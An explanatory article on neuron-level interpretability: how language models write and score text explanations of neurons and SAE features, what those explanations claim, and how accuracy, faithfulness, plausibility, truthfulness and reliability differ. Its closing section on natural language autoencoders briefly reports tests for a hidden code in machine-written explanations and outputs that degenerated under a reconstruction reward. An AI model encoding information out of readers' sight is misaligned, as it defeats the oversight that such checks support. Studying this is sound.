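# Truth and Reliability in Text Explanations of Single Neurons

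## Neurons, activations and automatically written explanations

A neuron explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one neuron in an artificial neural network responds to or does, such as "names of string instruments". Researchers have written these explanations by hand since the 1980s. Since 2023 they have also used language models to write hundreds of thousands of them, because even a modest language model has more neurons than people could examine. This work is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. An explanation can read well and still be false, and it is much harder to establish whether it is true than whether it reads well.

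### From a list of numbers to one number

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list travels up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The neurons sit in a part of every layer that has the name multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron does the same two things to the list h₁, h₂, …, h_d at a given token. It multiplies every number by a weight of its own and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias b. It then puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

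a = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. In the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, σ was the function ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a token's list has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the neuron has weights (1, 0.5, −2) and a bias of −0.3. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the activation is 0.2. On a second token, with the list (0, 1, 1), the sum is −1.8 and the activation is zero. A neuron fires when its activation is above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, this neuron fires on the first token but not the second.

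The activation then scales a second fixed list of weights, and the layer adds the result to the running list, which is how the neuron affects what the model does next. A unit is anything in a network that produces one number per input, and a neuron is the most familiar kind.

To find out when a neuron fires, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, the probing dataset, and store the neuron's activation at every token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this at OpenAI for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Their probing dataset held 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. That makes 3.84 million activations per neuron, which is too many to read, so people look at a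 selection. For each neuron, the files that OpenAI released contain the excerpts with the highest activations, random samples from several bands of activation strength, and an entirely random sample. Each excerpt is stored as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation at each one.

### Units that fire on unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input, and this makes them harder to explain than neurons that fire on only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An accurate explanation of such a neuron would have to be a list, possibly a long one.

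The usual explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. These directions overlap, so every neuron takes part in many patterns and fires for all of them. The overlap does little harm as long as each input contains only a few concepts, because concepts whose directions overlap then rarely appear together.

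Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simpler way such neurons can arise. For example, a network might use two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, to represent one concept as (0.7, 0.7) and another as (0.7, −0.7). The two patterns are at right angles, so they don't interfere, and the network could have given each concept its own unit. The first unit is still polysemantic, because its activation is 0.7 for both concepts.

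Some researchers doubt that neurons are as polysemantic as they look. Nick Cammarata, who originally had the idea for the OpenAI project, proposed in 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity comes from networks generalising across patterns that are in fact related (reported in Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). If so, some neurons that seem to fire on four unrelated things are responding to something those things share, which nobody has noticed.

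### Features from a second network

Researchers who accept superposition look for the directions instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of one layer of the original network. The SAE represents these activations as a sum of a few components from a very large set. It learns to reconstruct the activations as closely as it can while using few components. Each component is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each will stand for one concept.

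Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the arithmetic. If x is the layer's list of activations, the activation of a single feature is

f = ReLU(w · (x − c) + b)

where w is the feature's own list of weights, and b and c are further numbers that the SAE learns. This is the neuron's recipe over again: a weighted sum, then a nonlinearity. The SAE multiplies f by a fixed list of numbers, the feature's decoder direction, and adds up these products over all features to rebuild x. An SAE feature therefore yields one number per token, just as a neuron does. Researchers can run it over a probing dataset, collect the text on which it fires most strongly and write a sentence about it, without changing anything in the procedure.

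In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. When so few features are active at once, whether a particular feature fires at all can depend on the choice of text. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired in ten million tokens of web text, so an explainer would have no activations to work from for those features. The share fell to 1% when Paulo and colleagues switched to a dataset closer to the SAE's training data.

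Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of SAE features scored well above explanations of neurons, and for some years features looked likely to replace neurons as the unit to explain. Work from 2026 has renewed interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, and that neurons give as sparse an account of the model as SAE features do. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer instead of reconstructing its activations. In late layers, more than half of the activations came from learned features that closely matched a single existing neuron.

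### Explaining and scoring

In the procedure of Bills and colleagues, one language model writes the explanation and another tests it. They used GPT-4 for both. An invented neuron can illustrate the procedure.

Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on "cello" in one excerpt, on "guitar" in a second and on "violin" in three more. The explainer receives these five excerpts, with the activation written next to each token, and has to find what the strongly activating tokens have in common. It outputs "musical instruments".

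The scorer gets that phrase and a piece of text the explainer has not seen, but not the activations. It predicts, token by token, how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would fire. Bills and colleagues call this simulation. The table shows the neuron's real activations on one short sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10, alongside the predictions a scorer might make from "musical instruments" and from a narrower rival explanation.

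| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "musical instruments" | Predicted from "string instruments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drum | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to correlate the predicted series with the real one. With a for the real activations, s for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the Pearson correlation is

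r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

This correlation, called the simulation score, equals 1 when the two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The score is 68.8 / √(71.6 × 102.4), or 0.80, for "musical instruments" and 0.97 for "string instruments". The better explanation scores higher, but the broader one still gets a respectable score despite being badly wrong about drums, because its predictions match on the violin and on nearly all the zeros. Scale doesn't affect the score either. If the scorer had written 4 wherever it wrote 8, neither result would change.

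A real test covers several excerpts. Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activation at all, and the correlation is then undefined because the real activations do not vary. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts with very high activations (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Paulo and colleagues accept the mixture as a way to save money but note that it biases the result, because the strongest activations make up a far larger share of the mixture than of ordinary text.

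### What the first large run found

OpenAI applied the procedure to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and published every explanation with its score. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores were lower for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

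Lee and colleagues tried to get better results by changing the format of the explainer's input. Instead of a column of tokens and numbers, they gave it the plain excerpt, with the strongly activating tokens in brackets or listed at the end. This raised scores when the explainer was the weaker GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4, neurons drawn at random from every layer averaged about 0.12 regardless of format.

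The explanation for a typical neuron in GPT-2 XL barely predicted its activations. The explainer may have missed a pattern that a better one would catch. But OpenAI warned that a neuron may also have "very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly", either because it is highly polysemantic or because it represents a single concept for which people have no word. A low score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. High-scoring explanations can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited the best-scoring ones and found many errors.

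### Cheaper ways to score

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with two simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges from the explanation which of them make the unit fire. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges from the explanation whether the marks are on the tokens where the unit fires. For the invented neuron, the scorer would judge in detection whether the sentence about Ana makes the neuron fire, and in fuzzing whether a mark around "violin" is in the right place.

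Both tasks cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. EleutherAI, the research group where most of that team worked, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

The basic method of explaining and then scoring has outlasted the models it started with. Zhang and Wang still called it the standard pipeline in October 2026. Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse SAE features and their explanations, builds on the method of Bills and colleagues, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026). Some newer explainers work from a feature's decoder direction instead of from example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents one, but this explainer was trained on filtered Neuronpedia explanations, and one of its main tests measures agreement with explanations of the same kind. The paper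 distinguishes such agreement from correctness.

### Nobody wrote down what the units are for

It is odd that researchers have to fall back on comparing one machine-written sentence with another, because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 XL can inspect every weight and compute every activation on any text without measurement error. A biologist recording from a living brain has nothing close to this access.

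A neural network has no record of what each neuron is for. In an ordinary computer program, a programmer introduces each variable for a reason and may leave a comment beside it. A neural network's weights come from training, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error in the network's output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which introduced many researchers to this way of training, describes hidden units, which belong to neither the input nor the output, as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The task specifies what the output should be, and the training procedure has to determine the hidden units' states.

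Rumelhart and colleagues then interpreted individual units by hand, a task GPT-4 would later do in bulk. They had trained a small network on the family trees of 24 people, half of them English and half Italian, and they studied the weights of six hidden units to see what each represented. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. They had designed both the network and the task, but still had to work out these roles from the weights after training. Forty years later, Barez and colleagues describe the same situation, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Nobody ever had a list of intended functions for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons that could be used to mark GPT-4's explanations right or wrong.

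## What an explanation of a neuron claims

Even with a list of intended functions, we can't judge whether the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" is correct until we decide what it means. The phrase has no verb, so it could mean that the neuron fires on those years, makes the network output them, or represents them in some looser sense. We also have to decide whether the range includes 2000 and 2003, and whether "the year before 2002" counts.

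### From a phrase to a set of strings

Huang and colleagues turned such phrases into testable claims in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Years are abstract, but a language model works only with strings of text, so they defined the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings. For this explanation, the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and every other way of referring to one of those years, such as "the year before 2002". They included the end points, noting in a footnote that English usage varies on this and that explanations "often need their own explanations".

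Write E for the explanation, S(E) for its set of strings, a(q) for the unit's activation on a string q, and Q for the strings in the test. The claim is then:

for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E)

If a string covers several tokens, a(q) is the highest activation on any of them. "If and only if" means that the unit must fire on everything in the set and on nothing outside it, so Q needs strings of both kinds. An invented neuron could produce these results:

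| String | In the set? | Does the neuron fire? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2000" | yes | yes | right |
| "2001" | yes | no | wrong: predicts firing |
| "pizza" | no | yes | wrong: predicts no firing |
| "$5.75" | no | no | right |

The full set is infinite because there are endless ways to refer to a year, so any real test uses a finite part of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the four numerals alone would make a partial but robust test. A neuron that fires only on the numerals would pass that test but fail one that included "the year before 2002". Whether the explanation counts as true therefore depends partly on Q.

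An explanation's accuracy also depends on the threshold for firing. The invented neuron from the previous section had activations of 9 on "violin", 2 on "drum" and 1 on "the". With the threshold at zero, it fires on all three, so "musical instruments" makes one mistake and "string instruments" makes two. With the threshold at 5, it fires only on "violin", so "string instruments" makes no mistakes and "musical instruments" is wrong about "drum".

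### Concepts that come in degrees

Many inputs fit a phrase only to some extent. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define a concept as a function c(x) that takes an input and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present. A set of strings is the special case in which the function returns only 0 or 1. A neuron is a function too, f(x), from inputs to activations. To explain it is to search a collection of candidate concepts, C, for the one most similar to it:

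best explanation = the c in C with the highest sim(f, c)

Here sim can be any measure of agreement, such as the share of inputs on which the two functions have the same value. Under this definition, an explanation is better or worse rather than true or false, and some candidate always scores highest even if none fits well.

The numbers between 0 and 1 can mean different things. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), they can be the share of human raters who think the concept is present, or the activations that a scorer predicts, rescaled. The formula does not distinguish a 0.5 that comes from raters disagreeing about whether the word "fruit" covers tomatoes from a 0.5 that comes from a classifier's uncertainty about a blurred photograph of a tomato.

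### Firing, causing and representing

The set of strings and the graded function both state the input claim, which is that the unit fires on the inputs the explanation picks out and on no others. Readers may also take an explanation as a causal claim that changing the unit's activation changes the network's output in the way the explanation implies. Or they may take it to mean that the unit represents the concept, so that the network uses the unit's activation to keep track of the concept.

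An explanation can be right about what activates a neuron but wrong about the neuron's effect on the output. One example is a neuron in an early layer of OPT-66B, a language model from Meta. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a search of this model for token detectors. A token detector fires at least 95% of the time when one of a few particular tokens is present, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firing. This neuron detects "title", "titles" and "Title", so "the word 'title'" is an almost perfectly accurate description of its input. However, its output weights point towards "holder" and "sponsor" as the next token, and away from "title". It would therefore be wrong to take the explanation to mean that the neuron makes the model write "title". The model has 5,351 token detectors, and over 80% of them push against the tokens that trigger them, again judging by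 output weights. These weights are only a rough guide in early layers because later layers can transform what a neuron adds.

It is harder to say what the "title" neuron represents. It might represent the word itself, since its activation shows whether the word is present, or a guess about what comes next, since it also makes "holder" a more likely next word. The paper suggests that such neurons help remove information about the current token, in which case "represents" may be the wrong verb.

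Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition from the philosopher Freiesleben as a working hypothesis. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. The "title" neuron meets the first condition and may well meet the second, because the definition doesn't specify the direction of the change. So a neuron could represent "title" in this sense even though the natural causal reading of its explanation is false.

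Some researchers would want more than this. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) discusses McCulloch and Pitts's logical model of neurons, in which a neuron's firing stands for a proposition about the events that caused it. An analyst can describe every neuron by the class of events sufficient to make it fire, but the paper argues that this doesn't settle what an animal's neurons represent. Theories of representation disagree about what would settle it. For artificial networks, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. An accurate input claim ranks well below the top level, because a network might not use a feature that people can describe well.

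The causal claim also has more than one form. Huang and colleagues test whether the network uses a unit to carry a concept. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If the unit carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the output to "2001". A different causal claim is that the unit makes years more likely in the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that make year tokens less likely, yet fire far more often when the next token is a year. The paper's interpretation is that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and help the model reach a well-calibrated estimate. "Years" would be a reasonable label for such a neuron, even though it fires before the year appears and makes the year less likely.

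Even specialists can word these claims badly. *We Discovered An Neuron*, a weekend project by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, described a neuron in GPT-2 Large as one that "encodes for the word 'an'". One of the judges complained that the wording undersold the result, because it suggested a neuron that fires on "an" when they had found one that predicts "an".

### Explaining inputs or outputs

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this confusion by stating which function an explanation is meant to approximate. For an input-based explanation it is the function from input to activation:

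x → a(x)

A good explanation tells a person which inputs produce high activations and which do not. An output-based explanation approximates a different function, from the unit's activation to the network's output:

z → g(z, r(x))

Here z is any value a researcher might give the unit, r(x) is the activations of all the other neurons in its layer, and g is the rest of the network. Because r(x) varies with the input, the same change to the unit can have different effects on different texts, and a short output-based explanation has to summarise these effects. Oikarinen and colleagues consider only input-based explanations, the most common kind, but think an ideal explanation would describe both functions, perhaps in two separate texts.

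Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that an explanation should include the output side, particularly for people who want to control a model by adjusting its units. They give the explainer a list of tokens that the unit promotes, rather than texts on which it fires. One way to get the list is to multiply the unit's output direction by the matrix that turns the model's final numbers into a score for each token. Another is to fix the unit at a high activation and record which tokens' scores change most. Both methods take little compute, but they capture only what tokens can express, so they may fail for a unit that responds to, say, position in the text.

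One of their examples is a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business but promotes tokens about war. Neither fact fully explains the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes words about war in social and commercial contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based explanations by hand for 100 SAE features of the model Gemma-2. The two explanations were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that combined into a fuller account, and for another 23, the output-based explanation was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13, the explanations had no clear relation. Every explanation had passed the test for its type, input-based or output-based, so poor explanations are unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

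A single phrase can describe both what a neuron responds to and what it adds to the running list if the neuron strengthens whatever it responds to. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) identifies such neurons by comparing the weights that determine when a neuron fires with the weights that it adds to the list. The paper calls it enrichment when the two sets of weights point the same way and depletion when they point in opposite directions. In other neurons the two sets are at right angles, and an accurate input-based explanation then gives little idea of what the neuron adds.

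Some explainers now receive both the texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tells the explainer to rely mainly on the texts and to use the tokens only where they show a clear pattern. It also calls for short fragments without hedging. A reader who sees the label "Texas" may then have to guess whether the feature fires on Texas or promotes it.

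### Which inputs fit the phrase?

Even if everyone read explanations as input claims, they would still disagree about "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", GPT-4's explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL. "Specifically" could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that periods are the main example of the punctuation it fires on. If the neuron fires on every period and no question mark, the explanation is exactly right on the first reading but wrong about every question mark on the second. Huang and colleagues found an explanation of the same form, "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", which may or may not cover Paris.

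More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the words "related to". For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean only words that begin with those letters, or also other negative prefixes such as "un" and "non". A reader could ask a current language model to clarify, as a listener would ask a speaker, but the answer would amount to a new explanation, which would need testing like the old one.

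It can also be unclear whether a phrase refers to a word or to the thing it stands for. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature of Llama 3.1 with the machine-written explanation "references to coffee" and found that it fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before. No sensible reading of "references to coffee" covers coffins, so this explanation is wrong. A less clear case appears in *SAEVerbalizer*, which compares the explanations "forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" for a feature whose strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever". To choose between them, a researcher would need to know what the feature does on words such as "eternal", which the strongest examples don't show.

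Testing an explanation requires deciding whether each input fits it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of this work. It listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and judged whether the strings on which the neuron fired belonged in the set. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most mistakes concerned spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so the researchers used short programs for explanations about spelling. They also left out ambiguous sentences. This is reasonable for catching clear errors, but a vague explanation is then not penalized for the inputs on which it is hardest to apply.

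With human raters, disagreement is at least visible as the share who think an input fits the explanation. But many measures need a yes or a no. For these, Oikarinen and colleagues round at one half, so an input with 51% agreement counts the same as one with 100%. Whether people or models decide which inputs fit, every test of an explanation also tests those decisions. A judge with a broader notion of "related" would give the same neuron and explanation a different score.

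### Explanations in a formal language

Huang and colleagues consider restricting explainers to a clearer fragment of English. But readers would need training to interpret this fragment correctly, so the researchers suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. A program that returns "yes" or "no" for every string leaves no borderline cases, because the set it defines is the strings for which it returns "yes".

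*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives an idea of how far programs can go in explaining neurons. The researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all capitals, and measured how much of a neuron's variation each test accounted for. This worked well for neurons that respond to particular words, and it exposed distinctions that an English phrase would probably miss. For example, the word "on" can be any of four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalised and whether a space precedes it, and neurons that fire on the word can respond differently to these variants. Topics were much harder to capture. The researchers had to rely on the source of each text and on hand-labelled topics, and they acknowledge that many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised. A strict programming language would lose much of what makes English attractive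 for explaining these neurons.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a compromise, based on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. Their language has three basic elements:

| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string | "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | words in the semantic category | "red", "blue" |

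An explainer can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, or restrict them to a context such as politics. For the neuron with the full stops, it would have to choose between `[:symbol .:]` and something like `[:field sentence-ending punctuation:]`, which would remove the doubt about "specifically".

On the usual automatic tests, semantic regexes did about as well as English explanations for SAE features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two methods that produce English. Boggust and colleagues then asked 24 AI experts to read explanations and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The experts did at least as well with semantic regexes as with English on 9 of 12 features. One feature fired on forms of "expected to", but its English explanation included a remark that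 the phrase often indicates anticipation, which misled a participant about when the feature would fire. The researchers had chosen features with accurate explanations in both languages, so the study measures how well people understood the explanations, not how often explanations are true.

English explanations did clearly better on two features. One fires on days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who saw only `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature, while those who saw the English version wrote longer phrases. Brevity can also make an explanation wrong. For example, `[:field musician:]` wrongly implies that "guitarist" would strongly activate a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians.

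The notation also leaves some vagueness. It doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes "Fruit", though a further rule could fix that. Fields are harder to make precise, because someone still has to decide which words belong to a category. Boggust and colleagues found that explanations use more fields in later layers, where features are most abstract, so those explanations rely most on such judgements. For highly polysemantic features, the notation often produces long, incoherent lists of alternatives, while an English phrase might hide the same problem behind a vague general term.

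A semantic regex describes only the text on which a feature fires, so even a perfectly precise one would leave out the causal claim. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could distinguish features best described by their inputs from those best described by their outputs.

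## Accurate, faithful, plausible, truthful and reliable: five different properties

Even when everyone agrees on what an explanation claims, it can be good in some ways and bad in others. For example, "string instruments", as an explanation of the invented neuron that fires on "violin" and "cello", might match the recorded activations, match what the network computes, or simply convince readers. The language model that wrote it might have had strong evidence or guessed. Researchers often use the five words for these qualities interchangeably, although some describe the explanation and others describe what produced it.

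| Word | What it applies to | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | an explanation, read as one definite claim and tested on stated inputs | the claim agrees with the measurements |
| Faithful | an explanation | it agrees with what the network actually computes, whether or not anyone has measured it |
| Plausible | an explanation, for particular readers | they find it convincing |
| Truthful | the person or model that writes an explanation | the writer asserts no more than the evidence supports |
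| Reliable | an explanation, a procedure or a score | people can depend on it, in one of three senses |

### Convincing people and matching the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should evaluate the faithfulness of explanations of a model's decisions separately from their plausibility. They defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A text generator that learns from explanations written by people will tend to produce plausible text, with no guarantee that it is faithful. The worst case may be a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The models that explain neurons also learned to write from human text, so a sensible-sounding phrase is weak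 evidence that it describes the neuron correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. This is too strict for claims about which inputs activate a neuron, since anyone can compare a phrase with recorded activations. Their argument applies better to claims about what the neuron is for.

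They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will differ from the process on some inputs. If one counterexample made an explanation unfaithful, every explanation would be unfaithful, so they called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, an explanation of a neuron might be faithful for English prose but not for computer code.

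Papers differ on what an explanation should be faithful to. Yan and colleagues mean the neuron's function from inputs to activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches an explanation already present inside the network. Neither standard requires the network to be right. Camburu, whom Ambsdorf (2022) quotes in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, because a model can reach a correct answer in a different way.

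### True sentences and honest speakers

A statement is true if it matches the world and honest if the speaker believes it. Someone who misreads a timetable and tells a friend the wrong departure time is honest but wrong. Someone who misreads it and then lies might give the right time by accident.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but we can still judge an explainer's truthfulness by whether it distinguishes its evidence from its guesses. The explainer has seen only a few excerpts with their activations. "Fired most strongly on 'cello', 'guitar' and 'violin' in five excerpts" reports this evidence, while "string instruments" is a guess about all the text the explainer hasn't seen. The guess is more useful, and it is truthful if the explainer presents it as a guess, even if it proves false because the neuron also fires on "bow tie". Short, unhedged labels make it hard to tell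 whether the explainer is reporting evidence or guessing.

An explainer may also draw on the wrong evidence. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied verbalizers, language models that put another model's activations into words. The verbalizers answered questions such as which sport an athlete plays or which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods got 64% right on average, but so did the same model when given the original text and the question instead of the activations. When a verbalizer had knowledge that the other model lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. Such an answer can be true of the athlete but misdescribe the other model.

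### Three senses of "reliable"

People call an explanation reliable when they think it is safe to act on. How much evidence they need depends on how serious a mistake would be. An explanation that is good enough for browsing features may not be good enough for deciding which neuron to switch off in a medical model.

A procedure for writing explanations is reliable if most of the explanations it produces are true. Yan and colleagues call a procedure stable if it finds the same concept for a neuron on different probing datasets. A stable procedure can still be unreliable, because it can find the same wrong concept each time.

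In statistics and psychology, a score is reliable if it stays much the same when arbitrary choices in the measurement change, such as the random sample of text. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The number of letters in an explanation is a perfectly reliable score, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. Low reliability does limit validity, though. If two runs of a score correlate at r and their errors are independent, classical test theory implies that the score's correlation with the property of interest can be at most √r, which is 0.7 when r is 0.49.

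### Four invented cases

Suppose two explainers always describe the string-instrument neuron as "classical music". Their shared explanation is false, because the neuron fires on "banjo" and not on "symphony". Agreement is good evidence of truth only if the explainers would make different mistakes when they are wrong. Two language models that learned from similar text and see the same concert reviews could easily make the same mistake.

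Suppose an explainer writes "string instruments" in one run out of ten and something false in the other nine. The true explanation is no less true because it is rare, but anyone who runs the explainer once has little reason to trust the result. In 20 independent runs, the chance of getting at least one true explanation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a valid score could then pick it out. So running the explainer many times and scoring the results can be fairly reliable, even though the explainer is usually wrong.

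Another explainer lists every token on which the neuron fires. If the neuron depends only on the current token, the list can be perfectly accurate and the same in every run. It is also truthful, and as faithful as a claim about inputs can be. But it doesn't tell the reader what the tokens have in common. None of the five properties excludes this list, so an explanation also has to be short and informative. An explanation can also be useful even though it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but the highlighting would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

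The last case is a convincing explanation that fails outside the sample. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and a neuron with the explanation "lung opacity", which in fact responds to markings specific to a hospital. They also prove a bound on how far a sample can mislead. Let n be the number of inputs in the probing dataset, K the number of candidate concepts and δ the accepted risk of error. For the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, the measured and true values differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

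√(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023. The bound assumes that the images are a random sample of those on which people will use the explanation. If every pneumonia patient in the sample came from the hospital with the markings, "lung opacity" could score almost perfectly and still fail at another hospital.

### Putting a whole activation vector into words

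Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) show that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA takes the whole list of numbers, or vector, at one layer for one token and produces a few short paragraphs about it, rather than explaining a single unit across many inputs. Anthropic can't directly check whether this text is accurate. It instead counts an explanation as good if a second model can rebuild the vector from it (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

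Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives the vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h comes from, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

−‖h − ĥ‖²

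so it becomes more likely to write texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. This brought FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE went up.

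The team checked whether the information in the explanations was carried by their readable meaning. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced FVE only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. During training, the explanations also became more useful for predicting facts about the input and the model's behaviour, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one set of classification tasks.

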